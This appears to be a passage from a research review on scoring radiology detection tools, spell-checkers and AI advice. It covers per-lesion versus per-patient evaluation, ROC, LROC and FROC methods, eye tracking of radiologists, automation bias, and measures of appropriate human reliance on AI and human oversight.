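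The FDA's guidance on detection tools leaves more of the choice to the manufacturer. A study may measure performance per patient, per lesion or by another unit, depending on the tool's intended use and its expected effect on clinical practice. The guidance recommends calculating sensitivity and specificity from an explicit clinical decision, such as whether to recall the patient. It defines sensitivity as the probability of a positive test in patients with the disease, so recalling such a patient for the wrong lesion would count toward sensitivity.

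However, the guidance also says that true and false marks should be defined to fit the device's intended use, and it describes these devices as directing attention to parts of an image. Scoring by lesion fits that purpose better. The FDA allows manufacturers to report localization accuracy, but it generally recommends basing the primary analysis on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which in its standard form ignores location.

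### One image under three methods

An ROC curve shows how sensitivity and the false-positive rate change together as the cutoff for a positive answer moves. The reader rates each case, and the evaluator calculates both rates at every possible cutoff. Two related methods also take location into account. In localization ROC (LROC), the reader gives each case one rating and marks the most suspicious place. A case with cancer counts as a hit only if the rating reaches the cutoff and the place is right. In free-response ROC (FROC), the reader marks any number of places and rates each one. The curve shows the share of cancers marked against the average number of false marks per set of images.

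Suppose a woman has one cancer, in her left breast. On a scale from 1 to 5, a reader gives the cancer a 2 and a harmless area in the right breast a 4. The reader's rating for the whole case is 4, the higher of the two. The table shows how this case would count at two cutoffs.

| Method | What the evaluator uses | Cutoff of 3 | Cutoff of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC | Case rating of 4 | Hit | Hit |
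| LROC | Case rating of 4, with the harmless area as the most suspicious place | Miss | Miss |
| FROC | Cancer rated 2, harmless area rated 4 | Cancer missed, one false mark | Cancer found, one false mark |

The reader receives full credit under ROC. The mark on the harmless area does not lower the score, because the ROC false-positive rate includes only women without cancer. Under LROC, this case is a miss at every cutoff, so the curve cannot reach a sensitivity of 100%. Only FROC records the reader's weak suspicion of the cancer, and it also counts the false mark.

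LROC can be too strict when a woman has more than one suspicious area. In the previous section's example of a cancer rated 3 and a harmless area rated 5, LROC would record a miss, while FROC would record a hit and a false mark at a cutoff of 3. The rule Alberdi and colleagues used counts that recall as true-target, so it is closer to FROC than to LROC.

ROC analysis does make some allowance for lucky recalls, because it considers sensitivity together with the false-positive rate. Suppose readers identify a share s of the cancers, and recall the other women with cancer as often as they recall healthy women, at a rate f. Then:

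Case-level sensitivity = s + (1 − s) × f

s = (case-level sensitivity − f) / (1 − f)

Without prompts, readers in the British trial recalled 67.1% of the women with non-obvious cancers and 18% of the healthy women. The formula gives an s of 59.9%, close to the 58.0% that the researchers counted from the forms. A study that recorded only recalls could therefore have estimated most of the gap without spending six months tracing marks.

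The estimate depends on an assumption that did not hold in the MRI study from the previous section, where the formula gives 81% and counting gives 86%. The estimate also applies only to averages, so it cannot show which recalls were lucky, or whether a particular prompt drew the reader to the cancer or to something harmless.

### Whether AI marks the right place

Developers of detection tools need the same distinction when they test the software by itself. Yousef, Abouelkahire and colleagues (2019), in *Method and System for Image Analysis to Detect Cancer*, used FROC to assess their tool for mammograms. But Kerschke and colleagues write that only a few studies of mammography AI had checked location. Without that check, a mammogram with a missed cancer and a false mark elsewhere can count as a true positive.

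In one reported case, a woman in Münster had an invasive cancer in her right breast, and the human readers had recalled her for it. The AI product Transpara gave the cancer no score. It marked some harmless calcifications, scoring them 42 out of 95, and rated the whole examination 9 out of 10. An evaluator who looked only at the overall rating would conclude that the software had caught the cancer.

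Kerschke and colleagues therefore scored the AI by lesion. The recalled women had 305 malignant lesions. The readers had identified 295, and the work-up or later follow-up revealed the other ten. The table shows the software's results.

| What the software did | Malignant lesions | Share of 305 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the lesion automatically | 223 | 73.1% |
| Gave a score only after a person clicked on the lesion | 55 | 18.0% |
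| Gave no score, or the lesion was not among those recalled | 27 | 8.9% |

The study's sensitivity figure for the AI, 91.1%, combines the first two groups. That figure suits the study's intended use, in which readers have already found a suspicious area and consult the software before deciding on a recall. For a tool meant to draw attention to cancers readers have overlooked, 73.1% is more relevant, because readers will not click on a lesion they have not noticed.

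Human readers had already identified nearly all of the lesions in the study, so even the 73.1% figure does not measure how well the software finds overlooked cancers. The count of false marks is also incomplete, because it includes only areas that the readers had recalled and so leaves out the harmless calcifications with a score of 42. The mammograms date from 2011 to 2013 and the software was version 1.5, so current products may perform differently.

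## Whether a correct action shows that the error was noticed

Gadala's case for scoring results has a counterpart that favors scoring detection:

1. An alerting tool exists to help people notice things.
2. An evaluation should measure what the tool is for.
3. A person who acts on an item has noticed something wrong with it.
4. So an evaluation should score whether people act on real errors or targets.

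Alberdi and colleagues describe the purpose of mammography tools as helping readers notice features they might otherwise miss. They accept that a count of recalled women can show whether a tool helps, and for some evaluations that is enough. But a designer who wants to improve the prompts also needs to know how they affect readers' work.

The third premise, that people's actions show what they noticed, is harder to defend. People sometimes act without having noticed an error, or fail to act on one they did notice.

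### Acting without noticing an error

Gadala relied on this inference when she wrote that participants who changed a correct word "had reason to believe it was incorrectly spelled". This was often fair in her experiment, because participants were told to correct spelling errors and had little time for anything else. In ordinary writing, someone who replaces "preventive" with "preventative" may just prefer the longer word. Even in the experiment, switching between the "s" and "z" spellings of a word such as "organize" was weak evidence that the participant had seen a mistake.

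Participants can also get undeserved credit for changes they made as a matter of taste. The participant who replaced a misspelled "continuance" with "commitment" may have seen the error and chosen a word that was easier to spell, or may have disliked "continuance" and never noticed the misspelling. The decision is a true positive by either criterion.

The tool's own marks are a more serious problem. Someone who changes every highlighted word in an easy passage without reading them gets the same score as the tool under the Correct Detection criterion. With a standard correction for rates of 0 and 1, this person's d' would be about 1.2 at the specific setting and 2.1 at the sensitive one. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the sensitive setting had made the person much better at detecting errors.

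A successful repair is better evidence than a failed one that the person noticed the error. The tool in the experiment did not suggest corrections, so someone who changed "ellicit" to "illicit" almost certainly understood what was wrong. A failed repair of a highlighted word could easily be a guess. Detection-based scoring adds failed repairs to the true positives counted by result, so on highlighted words it gives extra credit to the actions that are the weakest evidence of noticing.

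When someone fails to repair a word that the tool did not highlight, they chose that word using only their own judgment, unlike when the word was highlighted. Counting actions on highlighted and unhighlighted words separately would therefore help. Gadala suggests dividing people's errors this way in future analyses.

### Using prompts as evidence

People can also notice something and then rely on the tool to judge what it is. In a 2003 study by Hartswood and colleagues, quoted by Alberdi and colleagues, a mammogram reader said that a prompt would probably lead to a recall. The reader added that the area did not look like a mass, but the woman had "quite difficult dense breasts". Other readers in the study treated the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall. The device's labeling warned against this, but Alberdi and colleagues point out that a warning helps only if readers realize they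 are doing it.

The forms from the British trial suggest that this was common. Readers judged many cancers more suspicious when they saw a prompt, including some they had also considered without one. If a reader had considered a cancer without the prompt but recalls the woman only because of it, scoring by lesion correctly records that the tool helped, but this does not mean that the tool helped the reader notice the cancer.

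Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, tested the influence of prompts more directly. In each of two experiments, just over 40 people without radiology training searched artificial images that resembled breast tissue. Each person saw 100 images in each of two conditions, and 40 of every 100 contained a cluster of calcifications. The tool showed a prompt, a colored circle with a confidence value from 1 to 100, only when the person clicked on a place to query it. The tool had prompts for 36 of the 40 clusters and for an average of two harmless places per image.

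Of the prompts they queried, the participants marked 87% of the true ones and 68% of the false ones as clusters. When they queried a place that had no prompt, they marked it 1% to 4% of the time. They were more likely to mark a place when its prompt showed a higher confidence value.

For true prompts, part of this pattern could come from the images, because the researchers gave higher values to clusters that people in an earlier study had found more easily. But they assigned the values of false prompts at random, and participants saw the value only after querying the place, so the effect on false prompts must have come from the number and not the place's appearance. The query suggests that the person was suspicious, but the decision to mark the place depended partly on the tool.

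In the second experiment, some images also came with an overall score from 1 to 10. On images that scored above 7, participants marked at least 34% more harmless places than on the same images without a score. The score had little effect when there was a prompt for the place they were judging, because they relied on the prompt's confidence value instead.

### Noticing a problem and leaving it alone

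Du-Crow's experiments also show that people can suspect something and then not act. In the first experiment, the typical participant queried about 108 places that had no prompt and marked almost none of them. Some of these queries may have been attempts to find prompts, but others were probably suspicions that the participant dropped when no prompt appeared. Four of the 40 clusters had no prompt, so some of those suspicions could have been right.

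The tool can have this effect before the person sees its output. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a mammogram reader who knows that prompts are coming may provisionally decide not to recall a doubtful case. If the woman has cancer and the tool misses it, that decision stands. The reader has followed the procedure and never reversed a decision because a prompt was missing, but might have recalled the woman without the tool.

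Another experiment in Gadala's thesis supports this idea. Eye specialists decided whether to treat patients at risk of glaucoma, some of them with the help of a risk calculator. Those who knew they would see the calculator's advice had a higher threshold for treatment even before they saw it.

All of these cases end in a false negative if the target was real. Detection-based scoring does not distinguish them from cases in which the person saw nothing.

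### Search, recognition and decision errors

Radiology researchers have long used eye movements to tell such misses apart. Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists looked as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, which are small growths that may be cancer. They divided the missed nodules into three groups:

- In a search error, the radiologist never looks at the nodule.
- In a recognition error, the radiologist looks at it briefly but does not pick it out from the background.
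- In a decision error, the radiologist looks at it long enough to recognize it but decides not to report it.

*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine used gaze to classify radiologists' errors. They counted a radiologist as looking at a nodule if their gaze came within 2.8 degrees of it, about 3 cm on a screen 60 cm away. They classed a look of less than 600 milliseconds as a recognition error and a longer one as a decision error. About 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

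By this measure, the radiologists had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. A prompt that only draws attention to a place should help most with search errors, and perhaps with recognition errors. It would do little for nodules that radiologists have already examined and dismissed, unless they treat the prompt as evidence. Prompts are not intended for this use, but it may be the only way they can correct decision errors.

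The proportions vary with the task. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, researchers have traditionally found the three kinds of error about equally common in images of bones, breasts and lungs. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation* describes a study of three-dimensional colon images in which most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. An evaluator therefore can't assume that Kundel and Nodine's percentages apply to a new tool.

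The 600-millisecond cutoff is also doubtful. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* notes that some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others, so a single cutoff may misclassify some errors. A radiologist could recognize and dismiss an obvious nodule in half a second, or look at a nearby rib for two seconds without seeing the nodule.

Still, long looks carry some information. In one study that *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* summarizes, radiologists looked at 65% of the missed nodules for more than a second. Performance also improved by 16% when radiologists reread an image with feedback based on how long they had looked at each place. This suggests that some unreported nodules had held their attention.

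But radiologists also look for a long time at harmless areas that they wrongly report as nodules. A long look shows that something held the person's attention, but it doesn't show what they concluded. Gadala adds that people sometimes look straight at a target without noticing it, which researchers call inattentional blindness. Eye tracking alone cannot distinguish this from seeing the target and dismissing it.

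### Eye tracking with AI support

Recent studies have used eye tracking to examine how AI changes the way radiologists read mammograms. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a small device in front of the screen that shines infrared light on the radiologist's eyes. A camera records the reflections, and a computer uses them to work out where on the screen the radiologist is looking.

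*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 radiologists who read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They read them with and without an AI product that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% (not significant) |
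| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% (not significant) |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds (not significant) |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Share of the breast covered by the reader's gaze | 11.1% | 9.5% |

The area under the ROC curve summarizes accuracy over all possible cutoffs, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Gommers and colleagues conclude that the AI made the radiologists' search more efficient, but there is no sign that the radiologists looked at the cancers any sooner with it. Much of the benefit may instead have come from how they judged the cancers once they looked at them. The extra second is not clear evidence of closer study, because they may have spent some of it on the AI's mark and score.

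*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small study of chest X-rays, found a different pattern. When software drew boxes around suspicious areas as the radiologists read, they reached the lesions sooner and looked at them for longer, but they also spent longer on the whole image and viewed more of the lungs. The boxes do seem to have directed the radiologists' attention.

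*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) focused on cases in which the AI was wrong. Ten readers from the British screening program judged 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. The AI missed the cancer in 14 cases and placed false prompts in another 14. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also paused on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

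*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the right area, and so overlooked the cancer. Reduced searching may be part of the reason, but the change in eye movements, less than one pause over a 25-second reading, is tiny compared with the change in decisions. The eye-movement rate covers the whole reading, so it cannot show whether readers looked at the cancers they missed. They could have looked at many of them and taken the missing prompt as reassurance.

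Surprisingly, in the cases with false prompts, readers correctly dismissed 39% of the healthy women with AI but only 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose images had three false prompts, two with a score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI, but only two did with it. Perhaps the readers took the low scores as evidence that the areas were harmless. If so, they used the prompts as a diagnosis, in the opposite direction from the one Hartswood's reader described.

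Because everyone read without AI first, the order of the readings could also explain the lower sensitivity and higher specificity. The readers might have been more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round.

### Recording what people check

Computers can also record whether people consult the relevant information before deciding. Skitka's students often followed wrong instructions from their automated aid even though gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it. The number of instructions they followed does not show whether they had looked at the gauges, but a log could separate students who didn't look from those who looked and followed the aid anyway. Gadala similarly suggests giving people who use spell-checkers a dictionary and recording which words they look up.

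Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, recorded whether people chose to see the prompts. Twenty students searched mammograms for cancers that the experimenter had added. When they could choose whether to see the prompts, they chose to see them on only 34% of the images. On the other 66%, no particular prompt can have influenced what they marked or left unmarked. An evaluator who had only their final answers might credit or blame the prompts for decisions made without them.

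However, people can notice something without querying the tool about it, so these logs are incomplete. In Du-Crow's first experiment, participants found an average of about 26 of the 40 clusters with the tool available, but the typical participant queried only 15 of the 36 that had prompts. They seem to have marked many clusters without querying the tool about them.

Checking does not guarantee a good decision either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which Pesapane and colleagues deliberately made the AI's advice wrong in some cases. When radiologists saw the advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 such cases. When they read the images first, they still changed a correct answer to agree with the AI in 61 of 180. A failure to look at the images cannot explain those 61 changes. The researchers could identify them only because they recorded an answer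 before the advice appeared.

### Misses and poor monitoring

A miss does not prove that the person was paying too little attention. Nobody can examine everything with equal care, so even a person who divides attention sensibly will miss some targets. To show that someone monitored badly, an evaluator needs a standard for how much checking would have been reasonable. Researchers often call paying too little attention "complacency", but Alberdi and colleagues report that Moray objected to the word in 2003 because it blames people for problems that often lie in the tool.

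In Kunar's experiment, for example, each condition had 1,000 images, of which 100 contained a cancer. The tool placed prompts on 305 images, and 80 of those (26%) contained a cancer. Of the 695 images without prompts, only 20 (about 3%) did. A person with limited time would have good reason to spend more of it on the images with prompts, but would then probably miss some of the 20 cancers in the others. Those misses alone would not show that the person had been careless. Whether the strategy is reasonable depends on how much time there is and how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm.

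People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Kunar describes an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did. Later studies found that people make fewer eye movements when targets are rare and need more evidence before they report one. A high miss rate in screening may therefore come partly from the rarity of cancer, whatever tool the reader uses.

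### What each record can show

Gadala suggests using a questionnaire to ask people why they made individual errors. For a misspelling that the person left alone, the possible answers include not seeing it, not knowing the correct spelling, and the tool not having marked it. For a correct word that the person changed, they include "I trusted the tool's prompt". The answers would distinguish cases that look identical in the edited text, but Gadala warns that seeing the word again while answering may change what people say. They may also be unaware that a prompt influenced them.

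| Record | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The action alone | That the person changed the word or recalled the woman | Whether the person noticed an error, followed the tool or had another reason |
| A marked location | Which area the person treated as suspicious | Whether the person would have noticed it without a prompt, and what else he or she saw and dismissed |
| A stated reason | What the person believes led to the decision | Influences the person was unaware of or has forgotten |
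| Gaze | Whether the person looked at the target, and for how long | Whether the person recognized it, and why he or she dismissed it |
| A log of checks | Which information the person consulted before deciding | What the person concluded from it, and what he or she noticed without checking |

Several records together can rule out explanations that a single record would leave open. Suppose an editor leaves "ellicit" unchanged. That action alone counts as a miss under the Correct Detection criterion. If an eye tracker shows that the editor looked at the word for two seconds, a search error is unlikely. If the editor also looked up "elicit" in the dictionary, they probably suspected a problem. If they then say they thought the word was probably fine because the tool had not marked it, the miss came from trusting the tool, not from failing to notice the error.

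## The same distinction when people accept or reject AI advice

Many newer tools give a complete answer, such as a diagnosis or a recommendation to recall a woman, instead of marking a place for someone to examine. The person using the tool must decide whether to trust that answer. An evaluator can score the decision by whether the person found the cancer or by whether the person noticed that the AI was wrong, and the label for the decision depends on which criterion the evaluator uses.

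### Two meanings of "positive"

In breast screening, a positive is a cancer, and in spell-checking, it is a misspelled word. When the task is to check advice, a positive can instead be an error in the advice. Suppose an AI recommends recalling a woman who does not have cancer, and the reader rejects the recommendation. The rejection is a true negative as a judgment about cancer, because the reader correctly did not recall her, but a true positive as a judgment about the advice, because the reader caught an error.

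| The woman | AI's advice | Reader | Label if the positive is a cancer | Label if the positive is an error in the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has cancer | Recall | Accepts | True positive | True negative |
| Has cancer | Recall | Rejects | False negative | False positive |
| Has cancer | Do not recall | Accepts | False negative | False negative |
| Has cancer | Do not recall | Rejects | True positive | True positive |
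| Has no cancer | Recall | Accepts | False positive | False negative |
| Has no cancer | Recall | Rejects | True negative | True positive |
| Has no cancer | Do not recall | Accepts | True negative | True negative |
| Has no cancer | Do not recall | Rejects | False positive | False positive |

The same decisions are always correct in the last two columns, so the share of correct decisions is the same, but sensitivity, specificity, d' and c differ. If the positive is a cancer, c describes how ready the reader is to recall women, and if the positive is an error in the advice, c describes how ready the reader is to reject the AI's recommendation.

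The difference can be extreme. Suppose an AI assesses 100 women, 50 with cancer and 50 without, and gives the right advice for 40 in each group. A reader who accepts all of its advice without looking at the images has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% for cancer, and a d' of 1.68, but catches none of the AI's 20 errors.

Scoring the advice also merges errors of commission and omission. A reader may recall a healthy woman because the AI recommended it, or send home a woman with cancer because the AI cleared her. Both are false negatives in the last column, because the reader failed to catch the AI's mistake. An evaluator who cares about the difference has to count the two separately.

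### Oversight as error detection

*Effective human oversight of AI-based systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats human oversight as a signal detection task in which the overseer must distinguish inaccurate or unfair outputs from acceptable ones. Benk and Miller summarize this argument in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), writing that people can act as safeguards only if their way of deciding reliably detects errors, which depends partly on how much evidence they require.

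*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places error detection between two other forms of oversight. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, ideally so well that the person and the AI together outperform either alone. Someone who rejected every output would catch every error but would be of little use by the standard of synergy, because they would also reject the good outputs.

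Gaube and colleagues include error detection, but they judge oversight as a whole by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a result-based standard. They say that successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. A radiologist might notice that an AI-written report is wrong but have no power to change it. Result-based scoring would count this as a failure, even though the radiologist noticed the error and the hospital's procedures were at fault.

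Noticing an error can also be useful when it comes too late for the current patient, because developers can retrain a system if overseers report a recurring fault. Some faults do not show up in single outputs. An overseer may have to compare many decisions, none of which looks wrong by itself, to find out whether an AI treats two groups of people unfairly.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to testing job candidates. In one kind of question, the candidate checks a draft that contains both unsupported statements and true ones. The hit rate is the share of errors the candidate corrects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true statements the candidate changes. The test needs both rates because a score based only on hits would reward candidates for distrusting everything.

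These definitions may mix the two criteria. If "corrects" means that the new statement must be right, the hit rate is result-based. But the false-alarm rate is detection-based, because changing a true statement counts against the candidate even if the new version is also true. The invented editor from the second section would have a d' of 1.29 under this mixed rule, compared with 1.71 under detection-based scoring and 1.90 under result-based scoring. The mixed score is lowest because both failed repairs and harmless changes count against the editor.

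A candidate can also get the AI to do the checking. When Peh and colleagues gave the test's own AI model the source material and a draft containing errors, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. A perfect correction therefore doesn't show that the candidate noticed any errors. Their solution is to switch the AI off after the candidate submits the work and then ask the candidate questions about it. All their evidence comes from simulated candidates, and they work for the institute that is developing the test as a commercial product.

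### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Most experiments on AI advice measure reliance, or how far people follow the AI's recommendations. A correct final answer doesn't show whether the advice made a difference, so researchers often ask for one answer before the advice and another after it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-outcome scheme that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023.

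| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |

Two measures follow from these outcomes:

Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

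Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. Someone who always chose the correct answer in these cases would score 100% on both.

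Suppose a person answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and an AI gives the right advice on 80 of them.

| First answer | Advice | Questions | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **79** |

This person's relative AI reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and their relative self-reliance is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Together, the two figures are based on only 30 of the 100 questions.

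### What the measures leave out

Both relative measures exclude the other 70 questions because the person's first answer and the AI's advice agree. Von Felten and colleagues explain that in such cases nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or reached the same conclusion independently. This is a good reason to exclude them from a measure of reliance, but doing so also removes the ten questions on which the person and the AI made the same mistake. Those may be the most dangerous cases for an overseer, because no disagreement prompts a second look. If the person reconsidered and corrected five of them, the final score would rise from 79 to 84, better than the AI alone, but neither relative measure would change.

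When a question has more than two possible answers, a person can also reject wrong advice and still choose a wrong answer. In two-option experiments, rejecting the wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the detection-based and result-based criteria always agree.

In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. For a patient with influenza, a participant might first answer "cold", see the AI suggest dengue, and stay with "cold". The participant was right to reject the advice, but their final answer was still wrong, so this is equivalent to a failed repair. It is not one of the four outcomes, because the first answer and the advice were both wrong.

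The four outcomes can also mislabel responses when there are three options. Suppose the participant starts with the right answer, influenza, sees the AI suggest dengue, loses confidence and changes to "cold". This fits the definition of over-reliance because the participant switched from a right answer after receiving wrong advice, but they never accepted the AI's answer. Similarly, someone who starts with "cold", receives the right advice and switches to dengue would fit the wording of "correct AI reliance", even though their final answer is wrong and differs from the AI's. Researchers can avoid these problems by recording the participant's first answer, the AI's answer and the participant's final answer, instead of only whether each was right and whether the person switched.

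### Three views of appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and identifies three views of what that means. Ten experiments took the traditional view and compared the final answer with the advice. Ten took the "appropriateness" view and used the two relative measures. Two took the "dominance" view and judged whether the AI's influence did good or harm. The table shows each view's label for every combination of right and wrong answers.

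| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | None | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | None | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
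| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | None | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | None | Beneficial reliance |

"Over-reliance" can mean different things in different columns. It is always an error under the traditional view, but under the dominance view it is beneficial when a person gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one. The measured amount also changes. In the invented example, the AI was wrong on 20 questions and the person ended up with its wrong answer on 13, so over-reliance is 65% under the traditional view. Under the appropriateness view, the person gave in to wrong advice on only 3 of 10 questions. The traditional figure is higher because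 it includes ten questions on which the person had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice.

None of the three views can identify a failed repair, because they record each answer only as right or wrong. The participant who rejected "dengue" and stayed with "cold" belongs in the top row, so the case counts as over-reliance under the traditional view, even though the participant did not follow the AI.

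In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants gave an answer before seeing the advice, so the relative measures could have been calculated for most of the experiments. Sixteen experiments reported how accurate the final decisions were. Twenty recruited people without expertise in the task, and Raees and Papangelis warn that such results may not apply to professionals.

### Reliance and the quality of decisions

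Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025) that researchers often confuse how much people rely on AI with how good their decisions are. In the invented example, the person's final answer matched the advice on 85 of the 100 questions, and 79 final answers were right. Someone who agreed with the AI just as often would get only 65 right if all 15 pieces of advice they rejected were right, but 95 if all 15 were wrong.

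A formula shows what else the evaluator needs to know:

Accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × q × r

Here a is the share of advice that is right, p is the share of right advice the person accepts, q is the share of wrong advice the person rejects, and r is the share of those rejections that lead to the right answer. With two options, r is always 1. In the example, accuracy is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.35, or 0.79. With more options, q measures how often the person detects wrong advice and r measures how often they then replace it with the right answer, so qr corresponds to detecting and repairing a misspelling.

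This distinction matters for hospitals that want a simple way to monitor their staff. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) suggests studying how often doctors override an AI, but warns against judging performance by that rate alone. A rate near zero could mean that doctors accept everything without thinking, that the AI is very accurate or that the cases are easy.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues separate two reasons why people get less from AI advice than they could. People may follow it too often or too seldom overall, or they may follow it in the wrong cases. In the invented example, the person and the AI disagreed on 30 questions. The AI was right on 20 of these, but the person followed it on only 15 and got 19 answers right.

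Whether 19 is a poor score depends on how well anyone could tell from the questions when the AI was wrong. If the questions contained enough clues for an ideal judge to tell every time, that judge would get all 30 right. An ideal judge who could follow the AI only 15 times would get 25 right, so the person loses five answers by following the AI too seldom and another six by following it on the wrong questions. If the questions contained no such clues, the best policy would be to follow the AI all 30 times and get 20 right, only one more than this person did.

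### Sensible decisions that turn out wrong

Fok and Weld make a related distinction in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if following the AI was a sensible policy, given how well the AI and the person were each expected to perform.

A doctor might read a type of X-ray on which the AI is right 95% of the time and the doctor 80%. The doctor cannot decide between two diagnoses, has no further test available and accepts the AI's answer, which turns out to be wrong. This is over-reliance if the decision is graded by outcome, but it was the right thing to do if graded by strategy. A doctor who rejects the AI's advice out of irritation and happens to be right gets credit by outcome but not by strategy.

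The two averages are only a starting point, because the doctor may know something about the particular case. If the image is blurred and the AI often fails on blurred images, the relevant figure is its accuracy on those images, and accepting the advice may not be sensible. An evaluator who grades strategy therefore needs to find out what the doctor knew, which is harder than checking whether the diagnosis was right.

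The costs of the two kinds of mistake matter too. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold when someone checks statements that may be wrong. In a simplified form, the checker should change a statement when the evidence is at least β times as likely if the statement is wrong as if it is right:

β = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [loss from changing a right statement / loss from leaving a wrong one]

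If one statement in ten is wrong, and leaving an error is as bad as making a needless change, β is 9. A sensible checker will then change a statement only on strong evidence, and so will miss some errors. If leaving an error is nine times as bad, β falls to 1.

Checking advice also takes effort. One experiment that Raees and Papangelis reviewed suggests that people are less likely to follow wrong advice when getting the answer right is worth that effort. For example, they may take more care to avoid sending an unprofessional email to a boss than to judge the mood of a tweet.

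Strategy grading can be too lenient when a person's job is to catch an AI's errors. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the overseer cannot tell which outputs are wrong, accepting every output is the most accurate policy, but it means the overseer never catches an error. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Here the fault lies in the oversight arrangement, and a good grade for the overseer's strategy would not make the system safer.

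### Wrong advice in mammography

A widely cited 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed how strongly wrong advice can affect experts. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, which expresses how suspicious a mammogram looks. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

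| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The scoring is result-based, because a rating counts as correct only if the final category is right. BI-RADS has several categories, so in some of the wrong ratings, the radiologist could have rejected the AI's wrong suggestion but chosen another wrong category. Suppose the right category is 5 (highly suggestive of cancer), the AI suggests 2 (benign) and the radiologist chooses 4 (suspicious). The radiologist would send the woman for a biopsy, but the rating still counts as wrong. The percentages of correct ratings are therefore a lower limit on how often radiologists rejected the wrong suggestions, and they don't measure how many women would have received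 the wrong care.

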